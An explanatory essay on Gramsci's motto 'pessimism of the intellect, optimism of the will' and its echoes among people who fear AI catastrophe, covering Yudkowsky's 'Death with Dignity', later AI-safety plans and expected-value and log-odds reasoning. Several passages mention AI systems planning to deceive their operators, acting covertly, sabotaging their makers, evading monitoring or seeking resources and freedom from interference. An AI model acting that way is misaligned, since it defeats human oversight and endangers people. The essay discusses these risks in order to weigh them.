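# "Pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will" as an attitude to existential risk

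## Where does the motto come from, and what did Gramsci mean by it?

"Pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will" is a political motto that combines a bleak, unsparing judgement of a situation with determined action in it. This attitude has an obvious use for people who worry about AI. Some of them think AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and doubt that anyone will solve alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend) in time. They keep working on the problem even when they have high doom estimates, the probabilities they give for AI causing an existential catastrophe (often written p(doom)).

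People usually attribute the motto to Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), the Italian communist leader and theorist whom Mussolini's regime imprisoned in 1926. He took it from Romain Rolland (1866–1944), a French novelist and opponent of the First World War. Pessimism of the intellect means judging a situation by the evidence, including the worst that may happen, without softening the conclusion for comfort. Optimism of the will means committing to act for a good outcome without first being assured that it is likely. The two halves don't contradict each other, because the second is not a prediction. Some translations use "intelligence" instead of "intellect" because the Italian word is *intelligenza*.

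### Rolland's phrase

Rolland wrote the phrase in 1920, in a review of *Le Sacrifice d'Abraham*, a novel by the young French communist Raymond Lefebvre. Fisher (1988), in *Romain Rolland and the Politics of Intellectual Engagement*, quotes the passage at length. Rolland loved Lefebvre's "intimate alliance" between a pessimism of the intelligence that saw through every illusion and an optimism of the will. Lefebvre's kind of bravery, he wrote, "does not need to hope to undertake and to succeed to persevere", words that Rolland himself put in quotation marks. He added that a sceptic who asks "What do I know?" cannot be certain of failure either, and so can ask "Why not?" about a plan for revolution.

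Lefebvre died before the phrase spread. Wohl recounts in *La Revolution ou la Mort* that in September 1920, hurrying home from Soviet Russia, Lefebvre and two companions set out across the White Sea in a tiny sailboat, and nobody heard from them again.

Rolland was describing one man's character and had no party in mind. In 1919 he had resigned from the committee of Clarté, a group of left-wing intellectuals that Lefebvre helped to found, and he wanted his "International of the Mind" to stay separate from every political International. Fisher reports that Rolland protected himself against despair by thinking in centuries, and did not expect his generation to see the end of the crisis it was living through. By April 1920, Gramsci had used the phrase for a very different purpose.

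### Turin, 1920

In March 1920 the management of the Fiat works in Turin changed the factory clocks for daylight saving time without asking the workers' councils, the elected bodies through which workers sought a say in production. Stoppages followed, then a lockout, then a general strike across the city in defence of the councils. Gramsci had helped found the Turin newspaper *L'Ordine Nuovo* ("The New Order"), and its issue of 3–10 April carried his polemic against the anarchists, who were among the strikers' most committed allies.

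In *An Address to Anarchists*, Gramsci (1920) wrote that the socialist view of revolution had two basic features, which Rolland had summed up in his watchword. The anarchists rejected the first, pessimism. The anarchist writer L. Fabbri had declared in 1914 that anarchists had an interest in repudiating Marx's pessimism, because a revolution born of extreme misery would require an authoritarian dictatorship, which might lead to state socialism but never to anarchist socialism. Gramsci objected that this rejected a bleak judgement because of its implications, and replied that the World War had terribly confirmed that judgement.

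Gramsci's pessimism was a judgement about the condition of workers. They were scattered through towns and countryside and worked under the threat of hunger and cold. They formed unions and cooperatives out of economic need, not free choice, and everything they did followed a course that capitalism and its state had set. He thought it "pure illusion" to expect people in that condition to start a revolution spontaneously and then sustain it. Optimism of the will was his response. Socialists had to organise the most conscious workers into "a great army of disciplined and conscious militants", who would prepare the rest. In his view, anyone who relied on the creativity of the masses and neglected that work was betraying them.

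Later users of the motto have mostly dropped both parts of this argument. For Gramsci in 1920, the pessimism was a claim that workers could not yet act on their own, and the will belonged to an organisation. He was writing when the movement was near its height, not in defeat, and he aimed this pessimism at people on his own side who thought that victory would come by itself.

Asad Haider traces the motto's history in detail in *Viewpoint Magazine* (2020) and makes both of these points. Gramsci's text supports him, with two small reservations. Haider quotes Gramsci as denying that the masses could express an "autonomous historical will", but *An Address to the Anarchists*, an English version first published in 1970, has "autonomous historical development", so the sentence is weak evidence for what Gramsci meant by "will". Haider also connects the motto to a remark about a disciplined party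 that spurs revolutionary creativity. That remark comes earlier in the address, where Gramsci predicts what anarchist workers will learn to value once they have a revolution to defend, though the lines after the motto express much the same idea in terms of vanguard elements and militants.

Three months later Gramsci judged the party harshly too. In an unsigned editorial of 10 July 1920, which scholars attribute to him and Haider translates, he blamed the Socialist leadership and the union confederation for leaving the mass movements without direction. The confederation had just told its members to do everything possible "while avoiding complications". He wrote that the party was declining into a merely parliamentary body that feared direct action. He called for an enormous effort by the communist groups inside it, and wanted the motto to become the slogan of every communist who understood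 the sacrifices required of a militant. In 1921 his group and others on the party's left broke away to found the Communist Party of Italy.

Gramsci objected to pessimism as a mood. In March 1924, when fascism was already in power, he complained in *Against pessimism* (Gramsci, 1924) about the pessimism hanging over the movement. *Luxemburg and Gramsci* (Doğan, 2024) quotes his reasons, which were that the mood was weighing on the ablest militants and threatened to bring political passivity, "intellectual slumber" and scepticism about the future. His remedy was to look squarely at how little the party had done and how much remained. Though bleak, this assessment gave people something to do.

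### The prison notebooks

Gramsci repeated the motto in the notebooks he filled in prison, on which his reputation now rests. In a passage from 1929–30, he treated Marx's talk of catastrophe as cold water thrown on the general optimism of the nineteenth century. He complained that new movements attract daydreamers with an easy solution to every problem. They need sober, patient people who do not despair at the worst horrors or get carried away by every silliness. La Voce di New York's *La peste che sta cogliendo l'Italia* (2017) prints the Italian, which agrees with Haider's English, and includes the preceding sentence, in which Gramsci writes that every collapse brings intellectual and moral disorder. The motto closes the passage, where it guards against elation as much as despair.

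In notes on Machiavelli from 1930–32, Gramsci distinguished pessimism from scepticism. Machiavelli had called for a prince who would create an Italian national state, and his aristocratic associate Guicciardini dismissed the idea as a daydream. Gramsci thought this scepticism ruled out historical change altogether, whereas "active and realistic politicians" could combine a real pessimism of the intelligence with an optimism of the will. Machiavelli's will was "concrete" in Gramsci's sense because it worked on existing forces and aimed at a new balance among them. Gramsci added that the prince's modern counterpart could not be an individual but had to be a political party, the body in which a collective will begins to take shape.

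Gramsci's best-known explanation of the motto is in a 1932 fragment on daydreams and fantasies. The daydreamer imagines that something has upset the mechanism of necessity and left him free to do as he likes. Someone who wants to change the present must instead turn his attention "violently towards the present as it is". The two halves of the motto therefore belong together because anyone trying to change the present needs an accurate picture of it to see which forces he can work with, and a flattering picture would hide them.

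In another note of 1932, headed "Optimism and pessimism", Gramsci criticized optimism itself. In Haider's quotation, he called it "nothing more than a defense of one's laziness", of irresponsibility and of the will to do nothing. He also called it a form of fatalism, because the optimist relies on factors outside his own will and activity. Haider uses the note to argue that Gramsci had moved beyond the motto's own terms. But Doğan, who cites the Italian edition, reports Gramsci as saying that optimism is *often* no more than this. With "often" included, the claim is a warning against a common abuse of optimism. Gramsci also left room for a justified enthusiasm, the kind that accompanies intelligent will and concrete initiatives.

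Gramsci also saw some value in fatalism. He wrote in 1930–32 that people who suffer one defeat after another can draw formidable strength from believing that history is on their side in the long run, as religious people do from believing in providence. But he thought this belief became dangerous once they had to lead, and that it made intellectuals passive when they adopted it as a considered philosophy. Optimism of the will has to supply the same endurance without any assurance of eventual victory.

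### Two letters

On 19 December 1929 Gramsci explained to his brother Carlo how he applied the motto to himself. He wrote that a man should never fall into the "vulgar, banal moods" of pessimism and optimism, and that his own state of mind combined the two and went beyond them. Whatever the situation, he pictured the worst that could happen in order to call up all his reserves of will and overcome the obstacle. Because he built no illusions, he was "seldom disappointed" in the translation Doğan uses (in Haider's, he had never been disappointed). He also armed himself with an active, persevering patience.

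The will in this letter is an individual's. Gramsci tells Carlo, in a sentence that Doğan quotes and Haider leaves out, that a man's moral strength has its source in himself, in his own energy and will. Haider does discuss the letter's personal tone, and argues that Gramsci's private situation was itself the political defeat he was trying to understand, with no party at hand to exercise the will. That is a fair account of Gramsci's circumstances, but by 1929 he was plainly using the motto for an individual's endurance as well as for a party's work.

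Gramsci took the motto back in a 1933 letter to his sister-in-law, Tatiana Schucht. He wrote that until a while earlier he had been a pessimist in his intelligence and an optimist in his will, and added, "Today I no longer think in this way." He said he had not decided to surrender, but he could see no concrete way out and had no reserve of strength left.

In 1929, Gramsci pictured the worst to call up his reserves of will, but by 1933 he had none left. He still judged his situation to be as bleak as ever, so it was his will that had failed. Haider takes the 1933 letter to show that the pairing breaks down at the level of the individual. Gramsci's own explanation is narrower. He says he was exhausted, and years of prison and illness might have exhausted him even if there had been a strong party outside prison.

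### Later uses

English readers probably owe the phrase to an editors' footnote in the 1971 *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*. The note, attached to the remarks on Guicciardini, quotes the fragment on daydreams that contains the motto. Haider thinks this note did most to popularise it. The Peruvian Marxist José Carlos Mariátegui, who knew Rolland's work, had used a similar phrase in 1925, "pessimism of reality, optimism of the ideal". He argued that people who mean to correct reality are pessimists in their protest against the present and optimists in their hope for the future, unlike the lazy optimist who thinks this is already the best of all possible worlds.

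Later writers have used the motto more loosely. On the British left, Marqusee wrote *On "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will"* to accompany a magazine column on the hopes and frustrations of revolutionary France in 1792. He credits Rolland, but also quotes Gramsci as writing that the challenge of modernity is to live without illusions and without becoming disillusioned. That sentence is not in the passage of the letter to Carlo as either Haider or Doğan gives it, and it reads like a polished version of the remark about illusions and disappointment.

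The columnist of La Voce di New York, writing about Italy in general, uses the "sober, patient people" passage to support the idea that we have a duty to cultivate optimism. Gramsci distrusted optimism as a frame of mind and had asked for something more demanding. In the Italian labour press, Il diario del lavoro's *L'ottimismo di Gramsci* changes "intelligence" to "reason", dates the idea to after fascism had triumphed, and concludes that Gramsci never lost hope. The date is wrong, since he first used the phrase during a workers' rising two years before Mussolini took power. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the letter of 1933.

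### Criticisms and replies

Haider writes that the motto, detached from its history, resembles "a poster on the wall of a middle-school classroom". He proposes reversing it to optimism of the intellect and pessimism of the will. Optimism of the intellect is his confidence that everyone can think and that people can govern themselves, which he draws from Gramsci's claim in the notebooks that all people are philosophers. He says explicitly that this is not a prediction about the future. Pessimism of the will is his view that a political will needs an organised form, that the old form (a party that seizes the state) has exhausted its possibilities, and that nothing has yet replaced it. He argues that preaching optimism of the will in such conditions means clinging to old forces when the task is to create new ones.

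A defender of the motto can reply that much of this disagreement is only about labels. "No adequate organisation exists" is pessimism of the intellect, because it is a judgement about the world, based on evidence and unwelcome to the person who makes it. Gramsci reached a similar verdict on the Socialist Party in July 1920. Haider's advice to experiment with new forms of organisation, with no guarantee that any will succeed, is optimism of the will in the sense defined above. His faith in ordinary people's capacities is a real disagreement, but with Gramsci's position in April 1920 more than with the motto. Gramsci's claim that workers could not act alone was about one time and place. Someone who thinks it was false, or is false now, can still agree that one should judge without seeking comfort and act without assurance of success.

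Another criticism from the left is that critical analysis and political will are more closely connected than the motto implies. Too much criticism feeds despair in the people who write and read it, and despair can paralyse the will. On this view, a movement also needs optimism of the intellect, meaning theories and concrete studies that map a more hopeful future while staying historically realistic. The political theorist Leo Panitch, whom Doğan quotes, used the same expression in 2016 to mean applying reason, ethics and imagination to the question of how to achieve the will's aims.

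Gramsci partly anticipated this criticism. In a notebook entry that Doğan cites, he defined defeatism as finding that everything is going badly without pointing out how one might solve the problem. A study of his last miscellaneous notebooks, *Pessimism of the Intellect, Optimism of the Will*, finds that he analysed the growing authoritarianism of the 1930s and worked on a strategy for the workers' movement in the same pages. So for Gramsci, the search for solutions was part of the intellect's work. The criticism does apply to the motto as a slogan, because its eight words leave out that search. Someone could follow it literally by cataloguing dangers and relying on willpower for the rest. Gramsci's writings can't settle whether bleak analysis weakens people's will, which is a psychological question.

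The remaining complaint is that modern users have turned a doctrine about parties into a private attitude. They have, but the private reading is as old as the motto. Rolland coined the phrase to praise one man's character, and Gramsci applied it to himself in 1929. The drawback of the private reading is that a person who relies on his own will alone stops when it runs out, as Gramsci's had by 1933, whereas an organisation can keep going when one of its members is exhausted.

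## How do people who fear AI catastrophe express this attitude?

No well-known writer on AI risk appears to have used the motto about their own work. Several express much the same attitude in other words, but this is not a sign of Gramsci's influence. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve alignment, readers quoted Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night" and lines by the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi and the novelist Isaac Asimov. Asimov comes closest to the motto when he writes that the good fight "has its own values", even if it must end in defeat.

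### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that was working on alignment long before the current AI boom. On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post on the forum LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". In the opening lines, which Lawfare quotes, he called it "obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem" and described survival as unattainable.

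He argued that MIRI had failed to solve the problem and that nobody else's approach would work in time. He imagined that research into the inner workings of AI models went well enough for someone at an AI company to warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, and nobody would know. The company would carry on because the warning was uncertain and its competitors were close behind. Even if the two most careful companies stopped, a third would build the same thing about a year later.

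Yudkowsky advised readers to stop tying their emotions to whether humanity survives, and to improve its odds by whatever small amount they could. He proposed measuring these improvements in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure). He told readers not to panic in public, lie to keep spirits up, or break ethical rules for schemes that would fail anyway. He was especially wary of people who assume that a doubtful plan will work because everyone is dead otherwise. He thought that someone who does this once will do it again at the next unpleasant fact, and will soon be planning for a world very unlike the real one. If humanity did survive, he expected it to be because some part of the problem turned out to be easier than he thought, and because people who still saw their situation accurately were ready to take advantage of that.

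Gramsci's warning about daydreamers was similar, and both men wanted an accurate picture for practical reasons. But Gramsci was looking for forces he could work with, while Yudkowsky had looked, found almost none, and was preparing in case he had missed something.

Many readers took the post as a surrender. One replied that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that he would never fight as hard for dignity as for a future he actually wanted. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's odds and his goal for the sake of argument, but objects that the phrase is depressing and would make its writer less effective. (To play to your outs is to play for the few cards that could still win you the game.)

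The post was dated April 1 and ended with an exchange in which Yudkowsky half-pretended that it was all an April Fool's joke, which added to the confusion. A colleague then explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that exchange were jokes. MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its staff to share Yudkowsky's forecast or his way of motivating himself. In a survey the year before, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the chance of AI going badly wrong at between 66% and 98%.

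MIRI's later actions contradict the charge that it gave up. In its 2024 strategy update, it kept its research going but expected to put policy and communications first, and Yudkowsky later wrote a book for the general public. He did admit in the 2022 post that he was trying "a little less hard", and described a milder version of the exhaustion Gramsci reported in 1933. He had burned himself out to some degree in earlier years, when he thought the odds were closer to even, and felt he could now be kinder to himself.

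### Effort without hope

Some people in the field shared the bleak forecast and struggled to stay motivated. In *Fighting without hope*, Akash (2023) wrote for people who think their projects are unlikely to help, and separated three things that usually go together. Epistemic hope is thinking that your plan is likely to work. Emotional hope is feeling good about the plan, whatever its chances. Effort is the time, energy and resources you put into it.

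Akash illustrated the difference with two invented characters, Bob and Carol, who both work hard on plans they give less than a 10% chance of success. Bob is proud of himself and his colleagues for attempting something so hard, while Carol feels frustrated, disappointed and hopeless. Akash suggested that when MIRI's leaders publicly lost the first two kinds of hope, onlookers assumed they had also stopped trying.

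This distinction clarifies what "optimism of the will" means. The phrase sounds like Bob's state of mind, but if commitment without assurance is enough, Carol has it too. It is more demanding for her because she gets no good feeling in return. Akash didn't know how people like Carol keep going, and asked readers for ideas. Suggestions in *Fighting without hope* include spending time with people one admires, remembering examples of work that seemed worthwhile, and checking whether low motivation is a sign that something is wrong with the plan.

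The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that people might have to rediscover older heroic virtues. In the Hollywood version of heroism, the hero gets knocked down in the second act and triumphs in the third. In the tragic version, he gets up again and fights with valour to the end, but still loses. Miller wanted people to commit to the cause in the tragic way, even if it came to seem "utterly irrational to keep fighting".

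Miller then gave a rational reason for doing so. He wrote that people can talk themselves into despair through motivated reasoning based on pessimism. A commitment that doesn't depend on today's forecast allows time for new information, a better strategy or outside help to arrive. This complicates the motto, which assumes that bleak judgements are honest and that comfort is what distorts judgement. If despair can distort it too, persisting despite a bleak forecast also protects against errors in the forecast. Another reader's model of the situation gave less than a 1% chance of success, but he had little confidence in the model and found that doubt close to hope.

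### The charge of pessimism

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online material, answers readers who suspect them of a gloomy temperament. They write that they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They call themselves "realists" who want neither a rosy picture to put their faith in nor a grim one to feed their cynicism. Gramsci told his brother something similar when he dismissed both pessimism and optimism as vulgar moods.

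Some people who fear AI catastrophe argue that superintelligence is a special case because developers have very little ability to choose what it would aim for, and most of the possible aims are bad for humans. They compare optimistic stories about AI with a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone can invent hundreds of stories that end that way, but the outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful steers towards it. The comparison shows why counting hopeful and gloomy stories is a poor way to forecast, but it doesn't show that a good outcome from AI is as unlikely as the purple whales. That depends on how well developers can steer the systems they train, and more optimistic researchers dispute that developers have so little control.

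The two authors also say there is hope. Humanity can "hit the brakes on AI development", they write, and with much more time it might learn to build superintelligence safely. This sounds very different from Yudkowsky's 2022 post, yet Lawfare describes his pessimism as stable since then. These can both be true if his forecast is conditional. He still expects everyone to die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but he now puts more weight on the possibility that governments will stop it from being built. In 2022 he wrote that the problem was not primarily social or political.

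### "Have we already lost?"

In April 2026, another insider reviewed the field's record in *Have we already lost?*, a series of forum posts that asks whether AI catastrophe has become both likely and outside the AI safety community's control. The writer's answer is no, but they thought it telling that the question had become hard to avoid.

The series begins with the plan that the writer and many colleagues were following in 2024. The first step was to buy time by having AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies, which were voluntary promises to halt development if tests showed that a model had dangerous capabilities. The second was to build AI systems powerful enough to speed up research but weak enough to control. The third was to use those systems to develop solutions before anyone built something more dangerous. The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise.

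*Have we already lost?* gives five reasons for gloom:

- Most companies' policies were weaker than the original proposal, which the writer had helped to produce, and Anthropic had loosened its own.
- AI was improving fast enough that nobody could rule out the almost complete automation of coding by 2028.
- None of the ambitious research programmes had paid off in a big way. These included attempts to reverse-engineer how models work.
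- Anthropic employed most of the field's skilled people, so any errors or commercial bias at one company had become a problem for everyone.
- The US administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need.

*Have we already lost?* gives more mixed reasons for hope. Almost nobody wants to die from misaligned AI, and the American public distrusts the technology, though mainly because of jobs and electricity use. Most government institutes and company safety teams had survived. Anthropic, which many in the field trusted more than its rivals, had caught up with OpenAI. The writer also hoped that European governments had become more willing to defy Washington, citing the troops they had sent to Greenland, but a reader pointed out that they seemed to have sent only about 200 people.

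The strongest reason for hope comes from alignment, where improvised techniques had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. As of April 2026, models were bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still useful for monitoring them, and the writer knew of no model that had deliberately tried to sabotage the company that made it. The writer conceded that all this might not hold for future systems, but it is direct evidence about whether developers can control AI, unlike public opinion or the balance between companies.

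Of these writers, this one comes closest to the Gramsci of 1920, who turned his pessimism on his own party. The writer admitted that some of the failures reflected "naivete" about policy. Readers objected that the series had mistaken one circle's plan for the whole field's. One also questioned the definition of losing, because other people might still be able to steer a situation that the AI safety community can't control.

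The writer promised to follow this assessment with a new plan. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, published a much more detailed plan. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes it as a wish list and a road map, not another prediction. The plan starts in a world much like the one in *AI 2027*, then sets out the best course of action the group could devise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, defended the exercise in a remark that concisely expresses the motto's attitude. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his view that it is worth telling people what they ought to do, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

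### Is the pessimism justified?

Estimates of the chance of doom vary widely, even among people who take the risk seriously. Around mid-2025, Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on the subject, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. Someone who debated him at the time estimated 3.38%, but had raised this to 17.42% about a year later, according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*. Nobody can estimate the risk as precisely as those decimal places suggest. *Varieties of Doom*, from late 2025, gives 12% but warns that a single number combines very different outcomes. One outcome it discusses is that humanity never conquers death, which most people would consider disappointing rather than catastrophic.

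Pessimism of the intellect requires judging the evidence honestly, so someone who does this and estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe meets the standard as well as someone who estimates 95%. The most serious criticism of the pessimists is therefore that they have misread the evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejected Yudkowsky's forecast in his March 2023 essay "Success without dignity". He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. Fairly basic precautions might be enough to keep the first human-level systems under control, and those systems could then help make their successors safe. He stressed that this was no reason to relax, because extra effort matters more when the outcome could easily go either way than when failure is nearly certain.

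*Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* differs from Soares's view mainly in confidence. It argues that there is too little evidence to predict how hard future alignment problems will be, and that careful companies can avoid causing a catastrophe themselves. The lack of evidence is a good argument against being nearly certain of either doom or safety. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response.

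The psychologist Steven Pinker is further from the pessimists. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, since a system can be very good at solving problems without wanting power, and that engineers build safety into technology as they develop it. He returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), where he distinguished AI safety from AI doom. The usual reply to his earlier argument is that a system could be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake. A capable system could seek resources and freedom from interference because they make almost any goal easier to achieve. Pinker's point about engineering is harder to dismiss, because developers do learn from failures. But they can do so only if the failures are small enough to learn from, and the pessimists deny that this will be true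 of superintelligence.

Critics of Plan A mostly made a simpler objection, that superintelligence isn't coming soon and so nobody should sacrifice much to prepare for it. Some recalled the failed prediction that AI would replace radiologists. One bad forecast about one profession is weak evidence for their view, though, and the general trend suggests they are wrong. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete is growing exponentially, and "Have we already lost?" reports that this trend held or accelerated in the year after METR published it in March 2025.

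### Private resolve or organised movement?

In Gramsci's 1920 address to the anarchists, the will belonged to a party. In "Death with Dignity" and "Fighting without hope", it belongs mostly to individuals. Yudkowsky hoped that many people's small contributions would add up, but he gave readers a way to think and behave, not an organisation to join. Akash's suggestions are about keeping oneself motivated, and Miller's hero could be entirely alone. This emphasis on individuals is closer to Rolland's portrait of Lefebvre, or to Gramsci's letter of 1929, than to the 1920 address.

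Others in the field think this individualism is a mistake. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* criticises "heroic responsibility", the belief that there must be some way for you to fix the problem single-handedly, as delusional. It argues that averting the danger will probably take many people who each do a small part, and that they may still fail. It adds that some people who feel the threat at every moment imagine that refusing to live a normal life is itself a way of fighting it.

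The campaign group ControlAI is an example of organised will. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the group reaches the public with advertisements and politicians with cold emails, then tells them about the risk. In little more than a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Alfour takes these numbers as proof that the people who had advised the group to stick to "current issues" were wrong. The numbers do show that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, although supporting a campaign requires much less of a lawmaker than passing a law.

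Even ControlAI's method differs considerably from what Gramsci had in mind, because it tries to persuade people who already hold power to use it, whereas his militants were to organise the workers themselves. ControlAI's method needs far fewer committed people, but it depends on the politicians it persuades continuing to act when they have more to lose.

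## Does it make sense to work hard when you expect to fail?

Working hard on something that will probably fail can make sense, because the case for an effort depends on how much difference it makes. A standard way to judge this is to calculate its expected value. Here that means taking the value of success, multiplying it by the marginal effect (how much the effort changes the probability of success), and subtracting the cost:

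expected value = (value of success × marginal effect) − cost

The expected benefit of reducing a risk depends on the size of the reduction, not on how high the risk was to begin with. Suppose a project would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.1 percentage points. That would lower the risk to 9.9% for someone who puts it at 10%, or to 89.9% for someone who puts it at 90%. In a world of about eight billion people, the project saves eight million lives on average in either case, without counting future generations, so both people have equal reason to back it.

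A doom estimate can still affect the formula indirectly. People who expect the world to end within ten years give up little by neglecting their pensions, but may give up a lot by spending those years away from their children. Most importantly, the estimate can change the marginal effect, because the same work may do less good when the odds are very bad.

### When bad odds weaken effort

Yudkowsky pictures humanity's chances as an S-shaped curve, with effort along the bottom and the probability of survival up the side. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. In mathematical terms, each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of survival. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are 0 when survival stands at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds has these effects:

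| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |

On this model, the project does about 24 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1%. Pessimism therefore matters a great deal to someone choosing between AI risk and another cause. Extreme optimism also reduces the good the project does, since the gain at 90% is no larger than at 10%.

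Nobody has measured how effort changes humanity's odds, so the fixed shift is an assumption. It is plausible if survival requires many things to go right, because fixing one rarely helps when the others will go wrong anyway. It would be a poor assumption if a single neglected measure, such as an enforceable treaty, could remove most of the danger.

Even on this model, very bad odds don't make effort pointless. A person's life's work might add only a hundred-thousandth to the log-odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 50%, that work would save about 20,000 of the people now alive, on average. If the chance is 1%, it would save about 800, which is still far more than most careers achieve.

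Pessimists may also be using the wrong probability. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* distinguishes the probability your best model gives from your overall probability, which must allow for the model being wrong. Suppose your model puts survival at 0.1%, but you think there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and the probability of survival is really 30%. Your overall estimate is then about 3%. The project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds now raises the probability of survival by about 0.22 percentage points, and roughly 96% of that gain comes from the case in which your model is wrong. Pessimists who admit they could be wrong therefore have a good reason to favour work that would help if they were.

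### Scoring work in log-odds

In Yudkowsky's log-odds scoring, people earn one bit of dignity each time their work doubles the odds of survival. He joked that a project could earn one by doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Raising the chance from 0.001% to 0.002% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%.

This scoring gives people a goal they can reach. Someone who thinks humanity almost certainly won't survive has little to look forward to if survival is the only goal, but a score in log-odds can rise a little every month. Researchers who train AI systems to play games sometimes similarly reward the system for clearing a level or picking up a key, because it would rarely win by chance. A reader who defended Yudkowsky's proposal argued that slightly altering your goal does less damage than persuading yourself that success is likely, because a false belief about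 your prospects spreads to your other beliefs and leads to bad decisions.

On this scoring, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 50% takes about 46 projects of the size in the table. The first ten add less than two percentage points in total and the last ten add about 23, but the last ten could not add that much without the earlier projects. Early work is therefore worth much more if many people will follow it up. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on that follow-up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, followed by more bad news.

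But log-odds don't reflect the size of the gain. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% saves more than 16,000 times as many lives as raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%, yet both add about the same amount to the log-odds. Using log-odds can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second policy is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a 0.32% chance, so anyone maximising average log-odds would choose the first.

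The same flaw could discourage people from finding things out, even though the method is meant to help them face the facts. If you think the chance of survival is 0.55% and could learn whether it is really 0.1% or 1%, learning it would lower your score on average. One suggestion in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post was to use log-odds for short-term motivation but base long-term plans on the actual probability of survival. That keeps most of the psychological benefit and avoids the bad advice.

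No method of scoring can justify work that has no effect. If the marginal effect is zero, the formula leaves only what the work takes from the person doing it. Optimism of the will therefore depends on the intellect for one belief, that action still has some effect and is more likely to help than to harm. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% can hold this belief, but needs evidence for it as for any other. Miller's tragic hero could fight on without it, but only because fighting is honourable. When Gramsci wrote in 1933 that he could see no concrete way out, he was close to losing this belief as well as his strength.

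### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (April 2022), Jeffrey Ladish takes the phrase "play to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that could still save a losing player. Players who are far enough behind do better to plan for drawing an out than to try to limit the damage, which is tempting but almost always fails.

Suppose your opponent will win next turn unless you draw one of two particular cards from a deck of 40. You have a 5% chance of drawing one. Preparing to use it makes sense even if this weakens your position in the other 95% of cases, because you will lose those anyway.

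This reasoning holds only if all the other cases really are losses. Ladish therefore distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. Suppose survival requires three independent things, with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%. The overall chance is 1%. Someone who raises the 10% chance to 20% doubles the overall chance to 2%, and can reasonably work on that one problem while doubting that the other two will go well. They lose nothing by planning as if the other two will go well, because their work would be wasted otherwise.

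A convenient assumption is different because humanity might survive even if it is false. If alignment is hard, for example, governments might still halt development, or researchers might solve the problem with more time. These possibilities count against some people's argument that we should act as if alignment is easy, since we are doomed if it's hard. A plan that works only if alignment is easy doesn't make either outcome more likely, and may prevent both if it involves building dangerous systems sooner.

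People also tend to make more than one convenient assumption. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, it has about a 0.24% chance of working. Each assumption may seem reasonable in such a desperate situation, and the planner may never multiply the probabilities together. Yudkowsky's rule was that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, you could make only one, ever. He complained that people who reason this way don't keep count of their assumptions.

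Readers of Ladish's post also objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, whereas card players know what is in their decks. Someone who sacrifices everything for the one out they can see may destroy others without noticing. One possible out is that the next few years go less badly than expected, in which case it would have been better to play cautiously and keep a strong general position. Another reader thought that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would work at cross-purposes.

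Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require, while he and others looked for one. This is sensible, but it makes his advice much less like strategy in the card game and much more like Yudkowsky's advice, which was to stay in a position to benefit from unexpected luck. Ladish called the two strategies identical in his original post.

### Do desperate odds justify desperate acts?

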